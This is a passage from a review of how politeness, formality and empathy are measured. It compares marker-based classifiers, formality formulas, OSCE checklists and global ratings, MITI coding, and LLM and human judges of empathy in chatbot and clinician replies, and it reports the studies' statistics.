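| Stack Exchange, tested on Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
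| Wikipedia, tested on Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |
| Stack Exchange, tested on Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |

The markers add three or four points of accuracy in every test. When the training and test requests come from the same site, they bring the program within three points of people. But they don't reduce the loss in accuracy from moving to a new site. Training on Wikipedia instead of Stack Exchange lowers accuracy on Stack Exchange requests by about ten points, with or without the markers.

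The test also used only the clearest cases, the most polite and least polite quarters of requests. On Wikipedia, all five raters agreed on which side of neutral a request fell for 51% of the top quarter and 62% of the bottom quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. An accuracy of 83.8% is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the half of requests that are only somewhat polite or impolite.

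### Markers that change sign

Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence tend to be polite, while those that start a sentence with it tend to be impolite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues explain that in the middle it often follows an indirect opening, as in "Could you please", whereas at the start it usually introduces an order, which can make the "please" seem insincere. Similarly, requests containing "you" have an average politeness score of 0.05, but the average is −0.30 when "you" starts the sentence.

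A checklist with a single item for "please" would give the word the same credit wherever it appeared. The researchers avoided this by adding an item for the word's position, which a program can detect. But each added item covers only one combination. Twenty yes-or-no markers form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and many of those groups would hardly ever occur in 4,353 requests, so nobody could estimate a separate value for each.

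Sarcasm also reverses the meaning of markers, and it is much harder to detect than position. Gratitude has the highest average on the list, but Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, quote a sarcastic forum post that begins "Thank you for bringing to my attention" and goes on to mock the idea that atoms are mere assumptions. Only the rest of the sentence shows that the thanks are insincere.

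Factors outside the text can also reverse a marker's effect. The study held social distance and power roughly constant by asking raters to imagine a co-worker, but both matter in the theory and vary in practice. When the researchers ran their program over about 400,000 requests, they found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to win election to a position of authority, and that they became less polite once they had it. A newcomer might well take a blunt request from an elected editor differently from the same words sent by an equal.

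### A formula for formality

Formality has its own formula, and it is even simpler than the politeness list. Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*, define a formal expression as one that is precise and keeps its meaning when the context changes. "I'll see him tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who knows the speaker, the man and the date, whereas "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999" makes sense to anybody. Pronouns, many adverbs and tensed verbs depend on context in this way, and nouns mostly do not. *Measuring formality through word frequencies* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 1995) turns the idea into a score, with each word class counted as a percentage of all the words:

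F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The authors illustrate increasing formality with "They destroyed a building", "A building was destroyed" and "The destruction of a building". The first has one pronoun, one verb, one article and one noun, each 25% of the words, so

F = (25 + 25 − 25 − 25 + 100) / 2 = 50

The last example has two nouns (40%), two articles (40%) and a preposition (20%), so it scores the maximum of 100. The middle sentence should fall in between, but "was" and "destroyed" are both verbs, so its score is also 50. The formula therefore does not capture a difference that its designers use to explain formality. They also point out that "thing" counts towards formality because it is a noun, although it is probably more common in casual speech.

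The formula's creators did not intend it for single sentences. The documentation of *formality*, a software package that computes the score, quotes their warning that a sample needs a few hundred words for the score to be even minimally reliable. On large samples of Dutch, the formula ranks types of language sensibly, with newspapers at 68.1, scientific texts at 65.7, novels at 52.5 and the speech of people without a degree at 40.1.

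### Ratings of formality, and the noise in them

Pavlick and Tetreault tested how well a program could predict the formality of individual sentences. They used 4,977 sentences from Yahoo Answers, 1,821 from blogs, 1,701 from professional emails and 2,775 from news. Five people rated each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). The raters were given only a brief description of formal language because the researchers wanted them to follow their instincts.

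The program used 11 groups of features, including capital letters, punctuation, contractions, word classes, sentence structure, hedges, and the words and short phrases in the sentence. Ridge regression combined them into a weighted sum, keeping the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. The table shows the rank correlation (ρ) of three scores with the average rating. The last column is a rough ceiling, calculated from the agreement between raters.

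| Source of sentences | Heylighen and Dewaele's formula | Flesch–Kincaid grade | All 11 groups | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Blogs | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Emails | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The ceiling arises because the average of five raters is noisy. The intraclass correlation for that average was 0.39 for news, so even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about √0.39, or 0.62. Dividing the program's correlations by the ceilings gives 0.79, 0.87, 0.82 and 0.77. Noise in the ratings explains most of why the program's raw correlation is lower for news than for email. The remaining shortfall from 1 is what the weighted sum fails to recover, either because the features leave something out or because adding them up loses it.

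Some disagreement among raters reflects the text itself rather than noise. Raters gave formality scores from −3 to 3 to a sentence that begins "Governor, if this was intentionally done" and ends with a vote for somebody to go to hell. Its average is −0.6, close to the 0 for "You should try herbal peppermint tea", which no rater found formal or informal. The average doesn't show that the first sentence is both formal and informal, so a program that predicted the average perfectly wouldn't show it either.

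The Flesch–Kincaid grade beat the formality formula on all four kinds of text, even though Kincaid and colleagues designed it to measure reading difficulty. It did badly when only the style changed. Pavlick and Tetreault had people rewrite 1,000 informal sentences to make them more formal, then tested how often each score could pick out the rewrite. The grade was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing, while the full program was right 88% of the time. Long words and sentences tend to go with formal writing, but when people made a sentence more formal, their most common changes were to capital letters and punctuation, which the grade ignores.

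The useful features also depended on where the sentences came from. Using only capital letters gave half the full program's correlation on Yahoo Answers, but about a quarter on emails. On Yahoo Answers, a program trained on news had a correlation 0.23 lower than one trained on Yahoo Answers.

### Models that use the whole text

Models that learn directly from raw text have since surpassed these figures, which are now a decade old. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), an early comparison, Aubakirova and Bansal trained a small neural network on the Wikipedia requests without giving it a list of markers. It labelled 85.8% of the test requests correctly, against 82.6% for the model that used words and markers. On Stack Exchange requests, which neither model had trained on, the scores were 66.4% and 65.2%.

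Aubakirova and Bansal then looked at which requests activated each part of the network. They found that the list had missed indefinite pronouns, as in "wait for anyone to discuss it", and emphatic punctuation, as in "now???", which had an average politeness of −0.71. Adding both to the list and dropping five weak pronoun items raised its accuracy to 83.8%, which closed 1.2 points of the 3.2-point gap. Part of the gap therefore came from features that could be listed once someone had noticed them. The remaining two points may come from more of these features, as well as from combinations of words that no short list could cover.

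Later models were trained on far more text before researchers adapted them to politeness. *TyDiP* (2022), a set of politeness ratings in nine languages, reports English accuracy of about 90% for two of these models and 80.8% for GPT-3 given an instruction but no examples. A model can score above the 2013 human benchmark of 86.7% because the average of three raters is noisy too. The task is harder on the full range of requests. In *Conversational Analysis of Daily Dialog Data using Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts* (2022), a language model's politeness scores, from 1 to 5, correlate 0.66 with human ratings.

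LLM judges now do very well on clear cases. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) tested GPT-4o on sentences that raters had scored above 2.5 or below −2.5 for formality. With a prompt based on Heylighen's definition, GPT-4o classified 98.0% of them correctly, compared with 91.2% for an existing classifier. The same theory of formality worked much better as a prompt for a model that is given the whole sentence than as Heylighen and Dewaele's formula in the 2016 test. The two tests are hard to compare, though, because Pavlick and Tetreault included sentences whose formality was less clear.

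### Other languages and hidden context

A second classifier in *Casual as an Anchor*, built for several languages, had apparently learned to call everything formal. It got every formal sentence right and every informal one wrong, for an overall accuracy of 17.5%. *TyDiP* shows a less extreme problem in models that learned politeness from English ratings. In several other languages, they fell far short of human agreement even where raters agreed closely, so noise cannot explain the gap. Current models may well have narrowed it, but politeness in one language is an unreliable guide to politeness in another.

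Overall scores can also miss a fault that a single checklist item, such as one for the form of address, would catch. Some languages build formality into their grammar, as French does with "tu" and "vous". *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that translation models became worse at choosing the right forms as they trained on more data (ρ = −0.46), while COMET, an automatic score for overall translation quality, stayed roughly constant.

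Off-record politeness is hard for any grader that has only the text. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used an LLM judge to label which of Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies a remark applied. The judge matched the researchers on 91% of 43 remarks, but only remarks that both researchers had labeled the same way were included. On 135 pieces of feedback on recitals, presentations and the like, it matched human labels 70% of the time. It identified all 31 bald on-record remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones.

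The human raters had known what the speaker privately thought. "It was interesting" is a polite understatement from somebody who gave the recital 0 out of 3, but may be simple praise from somebody who enjoyed it. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes recent theories that treat polite speech as a trade-off between being accurate, making the listener feel good and seeming both kind and honest. On such a view, the remark's politeness depends partly on how far it departs from the speaker's real opinion. As with sincerity, a longer list of markers or a more capable model would not help unless the judge also knew what the speaker thought.

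## Checklists and overall ratings of empathy in clinics and counselling

Medical schools mark students on how they treat patients. Examiners can observe cues such as a student's face, posture and tone of voice, which a politeness program does not receive. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared checklists with overall ratings in these examinations, often on the same performance.

### Stations, actors and score sheets

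The usual test is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden and Gleeson introduced in 1979. Students move through short stations, each with its own task, such as taking a history from someone with chest pain or putting in a cannula. Many stations use a simulated patient, an actor trained to present the same symptoms and worries to every student. Khan, Khan and Cho, in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, describe a typical version in Saudi Arabia with ten stations of six minutes each. An examiner at each station ticks off a checklist of steps while the student works, then gives one mark from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent) for the whole performance.

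Medical educators call that last mark a global rating, but they also use the term for a set of separate scores. Brian Hodges and Jodi McIlroy's scale for communication skills has four parts, which *Are different medical school admission tests associated with the outcomes* lists as empathy, coherence, verbal expression and nonverbal expression. The examiner scores each from 1 to 5. This is analytic scoring, much like a rubric based on Beardsley's canons. A study that finds global ratings better than checklists may therefore be comparing a few broad judgements with many narrow ones, rather than a single overall judgement with scores for separate parts.

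Checklist items range from plain observations to judgements almost as broad as a global rating. *Development and testing of a summative video-based e-examination* describes an OSCE in Mainz whose checklists cover empathy, active listening, eye contact and body position. An examiner can verify the item "took an open body position" at a glance, but cannot verify empathy that way.

### Do checklists recognise expertise?

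The best-known comparison comes from surgery. In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (Regehr, MacRae and colleagues, 1998), 53 surgical residents operated on bench models at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

The researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how consistently each method ranked the residents from station to station. Alpha was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating that followed it, and 0.85 for the global rating on its own. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' years of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The results were similar when the researchers predicted separate evaluations of the finished operations.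 Filling in the checklist first did not make a surgeon's global rating more reliable or valid.

This is good evidence that expert surgeons notice something about surgical skill that their checklists missed. It is weaker evidence about bedside manner, because a bench model has no feelings to respond to and a judge's rating of surgery can be checked against the physical result, such as a badly joined vessel.

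*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students on ward placements, family practice residents and qualified family physicians at psychiatry stations. According to Mahmoud's *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023), the experienced physicians scored significantly lower than the students and residents on the checklists, but significantly higher on the broad ratings.

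The usual explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and skip questions that no longer matter, whereas novices ask everything and so score higher on a checklist that gives one point per question. These items fail Dawes's condition that a higher score must always predict a better outcome. Asking about alcohol may be a good sign in a student who would otherwise forget to, but it may mean nothing, or waste time, when a doctor already has the diagnosis.

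Hodges and McIlroy compared global ratings with checklists again in *Analytic global OSCE ratings are sensitive to level of training* (2003) and found that the global ratings had substantially higher internal consistency.

Later work has weakened the case against checklists. The 1999 finding rested on two psychiatry stations and has not held up everywhere. When internal medicine residents in their first four years took a nine-station test on three occasions, checklist scores rose with training at all but one of the 27 stations. A 2015 systematic review of 45 simulation studies that used both checklists and global ratings concluded that the evidence for checklists was not as weak as many people had thought. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found that, in simulated paediatric emergencies, agreement between raters was above 0.9 with either method, and scores on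 both rose slightly with training. The study attributes this partly to careful instrument design and proper rater training.

Checklists can still perform poorly, as they did in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 people who took a certified emergency-care course. Its global performance scale correlated 0.85 with a nine-item competency scale but only 0.19 with the checklist. Of the three, only the checklist did not correlate significantly with a knowledge test. The checklist was also unreliable, which alone would keep its correlations low.

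The objection to checklists holds only in some cases, and most strongly where the items reward thoroughness and the people being tested are skilled enough to do well without being thorough.

### When the same examiner fills in both sheets

Many medical schools test their checklists by correlating the scores with global ratings. Mahmoud did this for 71 final-year students in Riyadh, each of whom saw three simulated patients. One physician at each station completed a checklist worth 30 points and rated four domains worth 20 points in all: clinical competence, communication, knowledge and empathy. The two totals had a rank correlation of 0.858.

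That correlation is high, but the same person produced both scores within minutes, so a halo effect could account for part of it. Mahmoud told examiners to add up the checklist only after entering the domain ratings. This stops them from copying the total, but they may still remember whether they had been ticking items or leaving them blank. The domain total also includes knowledge and clinical competence, which a checklist ought to capture, so the correlation is weak evidence about empathy alone.

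In the study by Khan and colleagues, one examiner again gave both the checklist score and the global rating at each station. Among 93 students, the checklist accounted for between 35% and about 86% of the variation in the global rating, depending on the station. In the second of two courses, the figures were 74% and 86% for two management stations, but 40% and 45% for two history-taking stations. In the first course, however, the figure for one history-taking station was 85%, so the type of task alone does not explain the differences. The researchers suggest that some of the spread may be due to different circuits having different examiners and actors.

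The choice of score sheet also changes what students do. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students did better on the kind of scoring they expected, whether a checklist or broad ratings, and worse on the other. Students expecting a checklist asked closed questions to gather facts, while those expecting ratings asked more open questions and worked harder to build rapport with the patient. A checklist that describes good consultations fairly well can therefore make consultations worse once students know about it.

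### Which items pick out the better communicators

Examiners can test each item on a checklist, as exam boards do with multiple-choice questions. Donnon, Lee and Cairncross did this for a 33-item communication checklist in *Using Item Analysis to Assess Objectively the Quality of the Calgary-Cambridge OSCE* (2011). A physician behind a one-way mirror watched 150 first-year students each spend 20 minutes with a simulated patient who had a cough. On each item, students scored 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "yes, but" and 0 for "no". The researchers split the students into halves by total score and compared how many in each half earned full marks on each item.

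| Item | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages expression of emotions | 89% | 23% |
| Empathizes with and supports patient | 89% | 25% |
| Introduces self and role | 97% | 80% |
| Attends to timing | 67% | 58% |
| Is not judgmental | 100% | 93% |
| Smoking history | 97% | 93% |

The two emotional items separated the halves better than any other item on the checklist. One of them, "Empathizes with and supports patient", is really a small holistic rating, much like "the message sounds warm" in the condolence example. Advice on writing rubrics is to avoid such items, but removing this one would have left the checklist without one of its two most informative questions.

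The comparison is weakened because the totals that defined the halves came from the same examiner and included the item under test. A physician who liked a student's manner might have scored "empathizes" and several neighbouring items generously. The figures show that the item correlates with the rest of the sheet, but they cannot show that it identifies students whom patients would find empathetic.

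"Attends to timing" hardly distinguished the two halves, even though it was neither too easy nor too hard, with 61% of students earning full marks. Donnon and colleagues put this down to teaching and planned to stress timing more in future. Alternatively, one tick for a whole interview may be a poor way to record timing, which can be good at one moment and bad at the next.

### Examiners and simulated patients

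*Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy* (Wright, McKendree and colleagues, 2014) compared how examiners and actors playing patients rated the empathy of 133 students in their final examinations at Hull York Medical School. At four stations, the examiner and the actor each rated the student from 1 to 5 without consulting the other. A 5 meant that the student consistently tuned in to the patient's perspective and concerns, and a 1 meant that the student delivered facts without sensitivity.

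The intraclass correlation between the examiners' and actors' marks was 0.645, and their average marks were almost the same. Agreement was highest, at 0.754, when students had to deal with concerns about a colleague's conduct, and lowest, at 0.502, when they assessed a suicide risk. The examiners and actors agreed much more closely than Diederich's essay readers did, but under easier conditions. Both groups had the same descriptions of each grade, and the actors had taught at the school for years and knew what to expect of a fifth-year student.

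Students with higher empathy scores also collected fewer penalty points in four long cases with real patients (ρ = −0.38, or −0.29 without one extreme student). They did no better at inserting a cannula or completing a prescribing chart (ρ = 0.07). If the empathy scores had only reflected general ability, they should have correlated with these practical marks too. Two practical stations are weak evidence on that point, but one examiner's halo effect can't easily explain the link with the long cases, because different examiners marked them.

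Agreement between observers and patients is often lower than this. In another set of 325 filmed consultations by 65 advanced students, two trained observers scored communication on the Hodges and McIlroy scale and agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with the empathy ratings that the simulated patients gave the same students. The observers had evidently learned to notice the same things, but not necessarily what the patients felt.

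### Coding empathy line by line

Global ratings and checklists both summarise a conversation, whereas a coding system divides it into pieces and labels them. A Geneva study, *Measuring empathy in OSCEs* (Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026), made it possible to compare all three methods on the same interviews. The team filmed 56 medical students, who each spent 18 minutes with one of five actresses. The actresses played patients with physical symptoms and a private fear, such as a woman who had had headaches for two months and was afraid of a ruptured aneurysm.

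The coders used the Verona system, in which they find each concern or cue from the patient and then label the student's response. A concern is an unpleasant emotion that the patient states outright, and a cue is a hint at one. Responses that acknowledged the emotion or expressed empathy, openly or implicitly, counted as verbal empathy. Two coders agreed well, with a κ of 0.87 for the patients' cues and concerns and 0.80 for the students' responses. The coders also scored eye contact, facial expression, head movement, posture and tone of voice from 1 to 5.

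The student, the actress and the outside observer also each rated the student's overall empathy from 1 to 10. The table gives the rank correlations of the actress's and observer's ratings with all the other measures.

| | Actress's overall rating | Observer's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own overall rating | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Coded verbal empathy | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Nonverbal behaviour, without the face | 0.39 | 0.66 |
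| Head movement | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Tone of voice | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Posture | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Facial expression | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Eye contact | −0.05 | 0.27 |

The nonverbal total leaves out facial expression because 16 of the students wore masks. For both raters, it was more closely associated with overall empathy than the coded words were.

Hepner and colleagues conclude that ratings by actresses and observers are valid measures of how empathetically students behave. The observer's ratings support this better than the actresses' do, but the observer was also one of the coders. Her overall impression may have influenced her coding, or the reverse, even though she did the two at different times. The actresses did no coding, and verbal empathy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks of their ratings. With 56 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about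 0 to 0.5.

Other features of the study probably lower the actresses' figures. Each actress rated only the students she met, so a generous actress would have raised her whole group's marks whatever the students did. The verbal score was also coarse. The median student made two empathetic responses in 18 minutes and nobody made more than six, so the 56 students shared a few low scores.

The actresses also answered the Jefferson Scale of Patient's Perceptions of Physician Empathy, a questionnaire of five items scored from 1 to 7. The total correlated 0.88 with their single overall rating, and the observer's two scores correlated 0.89. These correlations are weak evidence for summing, because the same person gave both scores and each item, such as whether the doctor understands the patient's feelings, is already a judgement of empathy that largely repeats the overall rating. The total of verbal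 codes can be calculated without first judging the student's empathy, and its correlations with the overall ratings were much lower.

### Counselling sessions and the MITI

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change, such as drinking less, instead of telling them to make it. To check whether a counsellor is practising it properly, trained coders use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which combines overall ratings with counts of particular behaviours. In its fourth version, the coder listens to 20 minutes of a recorded session and gives four overall ratings from 1 to 5, including one for empathy. The coder also counts behaviours including questions, affirmations, attempts to persuade, and reflections.

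In a reflection, the counsellor restates something the client has said or implied. Suppose a client says that his wife has started counting the empty bottles. "She's counting them now" is a simple reflection, because it adds little. "You feel watched in your own home" is a complex one, because it offers a meaning he had not put into words. The MITI turns counts of reflections and questions into ratios, and its benchmarks for good practice are two reflections for every question, with at least half of the reflections complex.

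Reflective listening is central to the MITI's definition of empathy, so a counsellor who offers almost no reflections will struggle to earn a high empathy score. But the manual asks the coder to consider every effort the counsellor makes to understand the client, not only the reflections. A few well-chosen questions may be enough for a counsellor to grasp the client's position exactly, while a counsellor who reflects every second sentence may understand nothing the client says. If the client was in fact touched that his wife cared enough to count, the coder still records "You feel watched in your own home" as a complex reflection, but may well lower the empathy score.

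A high correlation between the reflection count and the empathy rating on MITI sheets would need the same caution as Mahmoud's, since one coder usually produces both. The Geneva figures give a rough idea of what happens when different people produce the two scores. The Verona score, like a count of reflections, depends on what the listener said, and it was only weakly related to how empathetic the actress found the student.

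### Empathy and whether clients get better

Empathy ratings in counselling can be checked against whether clients improve, an outside standard that essay marking lacks. *Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples covering 6,138 clients. The average correlation between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome was 0.28, equivalent to about 8% of the variation in outcomes. That is a moderate link for psychotherapy research. It held broadly across schools of therapy and kinds of problem, but the results varied a good deal from study to study.

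In the pooled studies, ratings of empathy by clients, outside observers and the therapists themselves all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, which measure how well a therapist can say what the client was thinking or feeling. Reading a client accurately may do little good unless the client can tell that the therapist has understood.

Clients' ratings of empathy could correlate with outcomes even if empathy doesn't help, since people who are getting better may think more kindly of their therapists. Observers' ratings are less open to this problem, although an observer may also rate a therapist more highly when a session is going well. The measures in the meta-analysis were mostly ratings, so it cannot show whether a count of reflections would predict recovery better or worse than a MITI coder's global score for empathy. It does give overall ratings of empathy some support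 that ratings of prose style lack, because it relates them to clients' outcomes and not only to other people's opinions.

### Why the counts and the ratings differ

Part of the difference is timing. Two students might both tell the Geneva patient who fears an aneurysm, "That sounds frightening." One says it when she first mentions her fear and then waits. The other says it four minutes later, just before asking about allergies. Both would get the mark for an item such as "expresses empathy". The Verona system does better because it ties each response to the cue that prompted it, but its codes do not record how long the student waited afterwards or whether the patient felt able to go on.

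Aptness is even harder to count, because it depends on the patient and the point in the conversation. "That sounds frightening" suits a patient who is frightened but may irritate one who is mainly angry about a delayed scan. A code can require the student to name the right emotion, and a careful coder can check that, but someone still has to judge which emotion was the right one.

A rubric can include nonverbal behaviour, and the Geneva results suggest that it should, because the nonverbal total was more closely related than the coded words to both raters' overall scores. But eye contact, a common item on communication checklists and the easiest behaviour to tick off, was the least useful. It had essentially no relation to what the actresses felt (−0.05). A steady gaze can comfort a patient or unnerve her, and a student who looks down while the patient is crying may be showing tact.

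Empathy ratings depend on who gives them, even when nothing is wrong with the items. Students are the worst judges of their own empathy. In Geneva, their self-ratings were almost unrelated to anyone else's ratings, and Hepner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students' scores on a self-report empathy questionnaire correlated only about 0.2 with simulated patients' ratings. They also describe a randomised trial of empathy training in which actors and experts rated trained students higher than untrained ones, but the students' own ratings did not differ between the groups.

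The choice between patients and observers as raters is less clear. An observer sees whether a student conveys empathy and can explain a mark in the terms students have been taught, while the patient knows whether she felt it. If empathy is something one person experiences from another, the patient's rating seems the natural standard, but in most of these studies the patient is an actor rating a stranger for an examination. She knows that her fear of an aneurysm is scripted, and a real patient with the same headache might need something quite different from the same student.

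## Component scores and perceived empathy in chatbot replies

If component scores can account for perceived empathy anywhere, they should do so in chatbot replies, because the reader has only the words and a grader can read the same words. A patient judging a medical student also sees the student's face and hears their voice.

### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a framework for scoring empathy in online forums where people post about their troubles and untrained volunteers reply. It has three components. An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. An interpretation shows an understanding of what the person feels or has experienced. An exploration asks about feelings or experiences that the person has not mentioned. The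 grader scores each component 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. The table gives the paper's examples of replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

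Suppose a volunteer answers that post with "I'm so sorry, this must be terrifying. What happened?" The apology states the volunteer's own feeling and scores 2. The next phrase names what the person is probably feeling and also scores 2. The question would suit almost any post, so it scores 1, for a total of 5 out of 6.

A second volunteer writes, "Put both feet on the floor and breathe out slowly. I'll stay here until it passes." EPITOME gives no points for advice. The promise to stay hints at concern, so the total is probably 1, but someone close to an anxiety attack might well prefer this reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its reader perceives. They scored expressed empathy because collecting ratings from people in distress is difficult and ethically risky.

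Eight trained freelancers scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, and their agreement averaged κ = 0.69. The researchers trained a program on these scores and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from the support network TalkLife. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6 when they added up the three components. *REALTALK* (2025), a dataset of conversations that lasted 21 days, uses the same sum in a grading prompt.

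Adding the scores makes the three components interchangeable, but people on TalkLife responded to them differently. Strong expressions of empathy generally got about 45% more likes from the person who had posted. Strong explorations got 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers, presumably because people answer a question instead of liking it. An exploration point therefore counts for or against a reply depending on whether the researcher measures answers or likes.

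The program also lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the original post and kept only the reply. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any component, though a measure that gives the rarer scores equal weight fell by up to 8. The program seems mostly to detect whether a reply contains the right kind of phrase, and only partly whether the phrase suits the person.

### Readers' ratings of whole replies

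Much of the current interest in chatbot empathy goes back to Ayers and colleagues (2023). According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, they took 195 patient questions from an online forum and had clinicians rate a physician's answer and ChatGPT's answer to each, without knowing which was which. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic (at least 4 out of 5), compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

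The physicians were answering strangers in their spare time. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused some of these answers in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* and warned that they probably don't show how physicians write to their own patients. Later experiments recruited people who were trying to be empathetic.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht's *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human. In two of the experiments, the humans were volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them in all four experiments. But only five crisis volunteers wrote replies, and they were trained for telephone calls,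 where pauses and changes of voice can convey much of the compassion.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer 101 Reddit posts as a close friend of the poster would. Three LLMs answered the same posts, and 500 other people rated the replies without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71 out of 5 for empathy, and the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The researchers also cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, by an average of about half a standard deviation.

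AI-written text does not always rate higher for empathy than physicians' text. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave at least 4 out of 5 for empathy to 43.0% of the physicians' texts, 42.1% of the AI's texts, and 85.2% of the AI drafts that a physician had revised.

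### How much of the rating the components explain

Ruben and colleagues collected component scores and overall empathy ratings for the same replies. They took 65 of the Ayers questions, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Eleven research assistants, who did not know who had written the replies, scored them on 13 items, such as validating the patient's emotions, reassurance, and seeming rushed. Five or six assistants scored each reply, and the researchers averaged their scores. Separate readers, recruited online, each imagined being the patient and rated the empathy of a single reply. Because different people scored the items and rated the empathy, one grader's halo effect could not create a correlation between the two.

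The researchers grouped items that tended to occur together, weighting them equally, which gave four groups for ChatGPT's replies and three for the physicians'. A regression on the groups explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' replies, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. Both figures are inflated because the regression weights were fitted to these same replies, and the usual correction lowers them to about 60% and 17%. However, chance differences between readers lower both figures, because only about 11 people rated each reply.

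The coding only partly supports one possible explanation for the gap, that ChatGPT's replies were too alike to score differently on the items. The physicians' replies varied more in how rushed they seemed (a standard deviation of 0.60 against 0.31), but ChatGPT's varied more in how much they validated the patient's feelings (0.81 against 0.45).

The same phrase may also be stronger evidence of a careful answer when a physician writes it. A physician who takes the trouble to write "it's understandable that you're worried" has probably taken trouble over the rest of the answer too, while a chatbot may produce the phrase by default. A checklist item for the phrase would then predict ratings well for human replies and badly for chatbot replies. A developer who tests the checklist only on human replies would not notice the problem.

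In *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024), raters marked which kinds of supportive remark each conversation contained and scored four aspects of perceived empathy. Most kinds of remark were related to only some of the four aspects. The aspects' rank correlations with overall satisfaction ranged from 0.099 for sympathy to 0.580. A list of remarks therefore gives some information about perceived empathy, but a single total hides which aspects each remark is related to.

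A framework can also give points for something readers don't mind going without. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 0.9% to 10.9% of replies asked the person a question, depending on the model, so most would score 0 for exploration in EPITOME. Readers still rated the replies above those of people with psychology degrees. However, they rated each reply in isolation, and the benefit of a good question may only appear in the next exchange.

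### Which components graders score reliably

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how experts, crowd workers and LLMs judged 200 conversations. It uses four frameworks, including EPITOME and a new one called Lend an Ear, with 21 components in all. Three experts scored every conversation. For some of the components, the table gives the median weighted κ between pairs of experts, and the κ between the experts' median score and the score from the LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro.

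| Component | Framework | Between experts | Experts and LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Empathy, as one question | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 |
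| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Experts agreed most about questions and advice, which are easy to find in a text. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding, which is closer to what most people mean by empathy. A checklist of only the reliable components would mostly count questions and advice.

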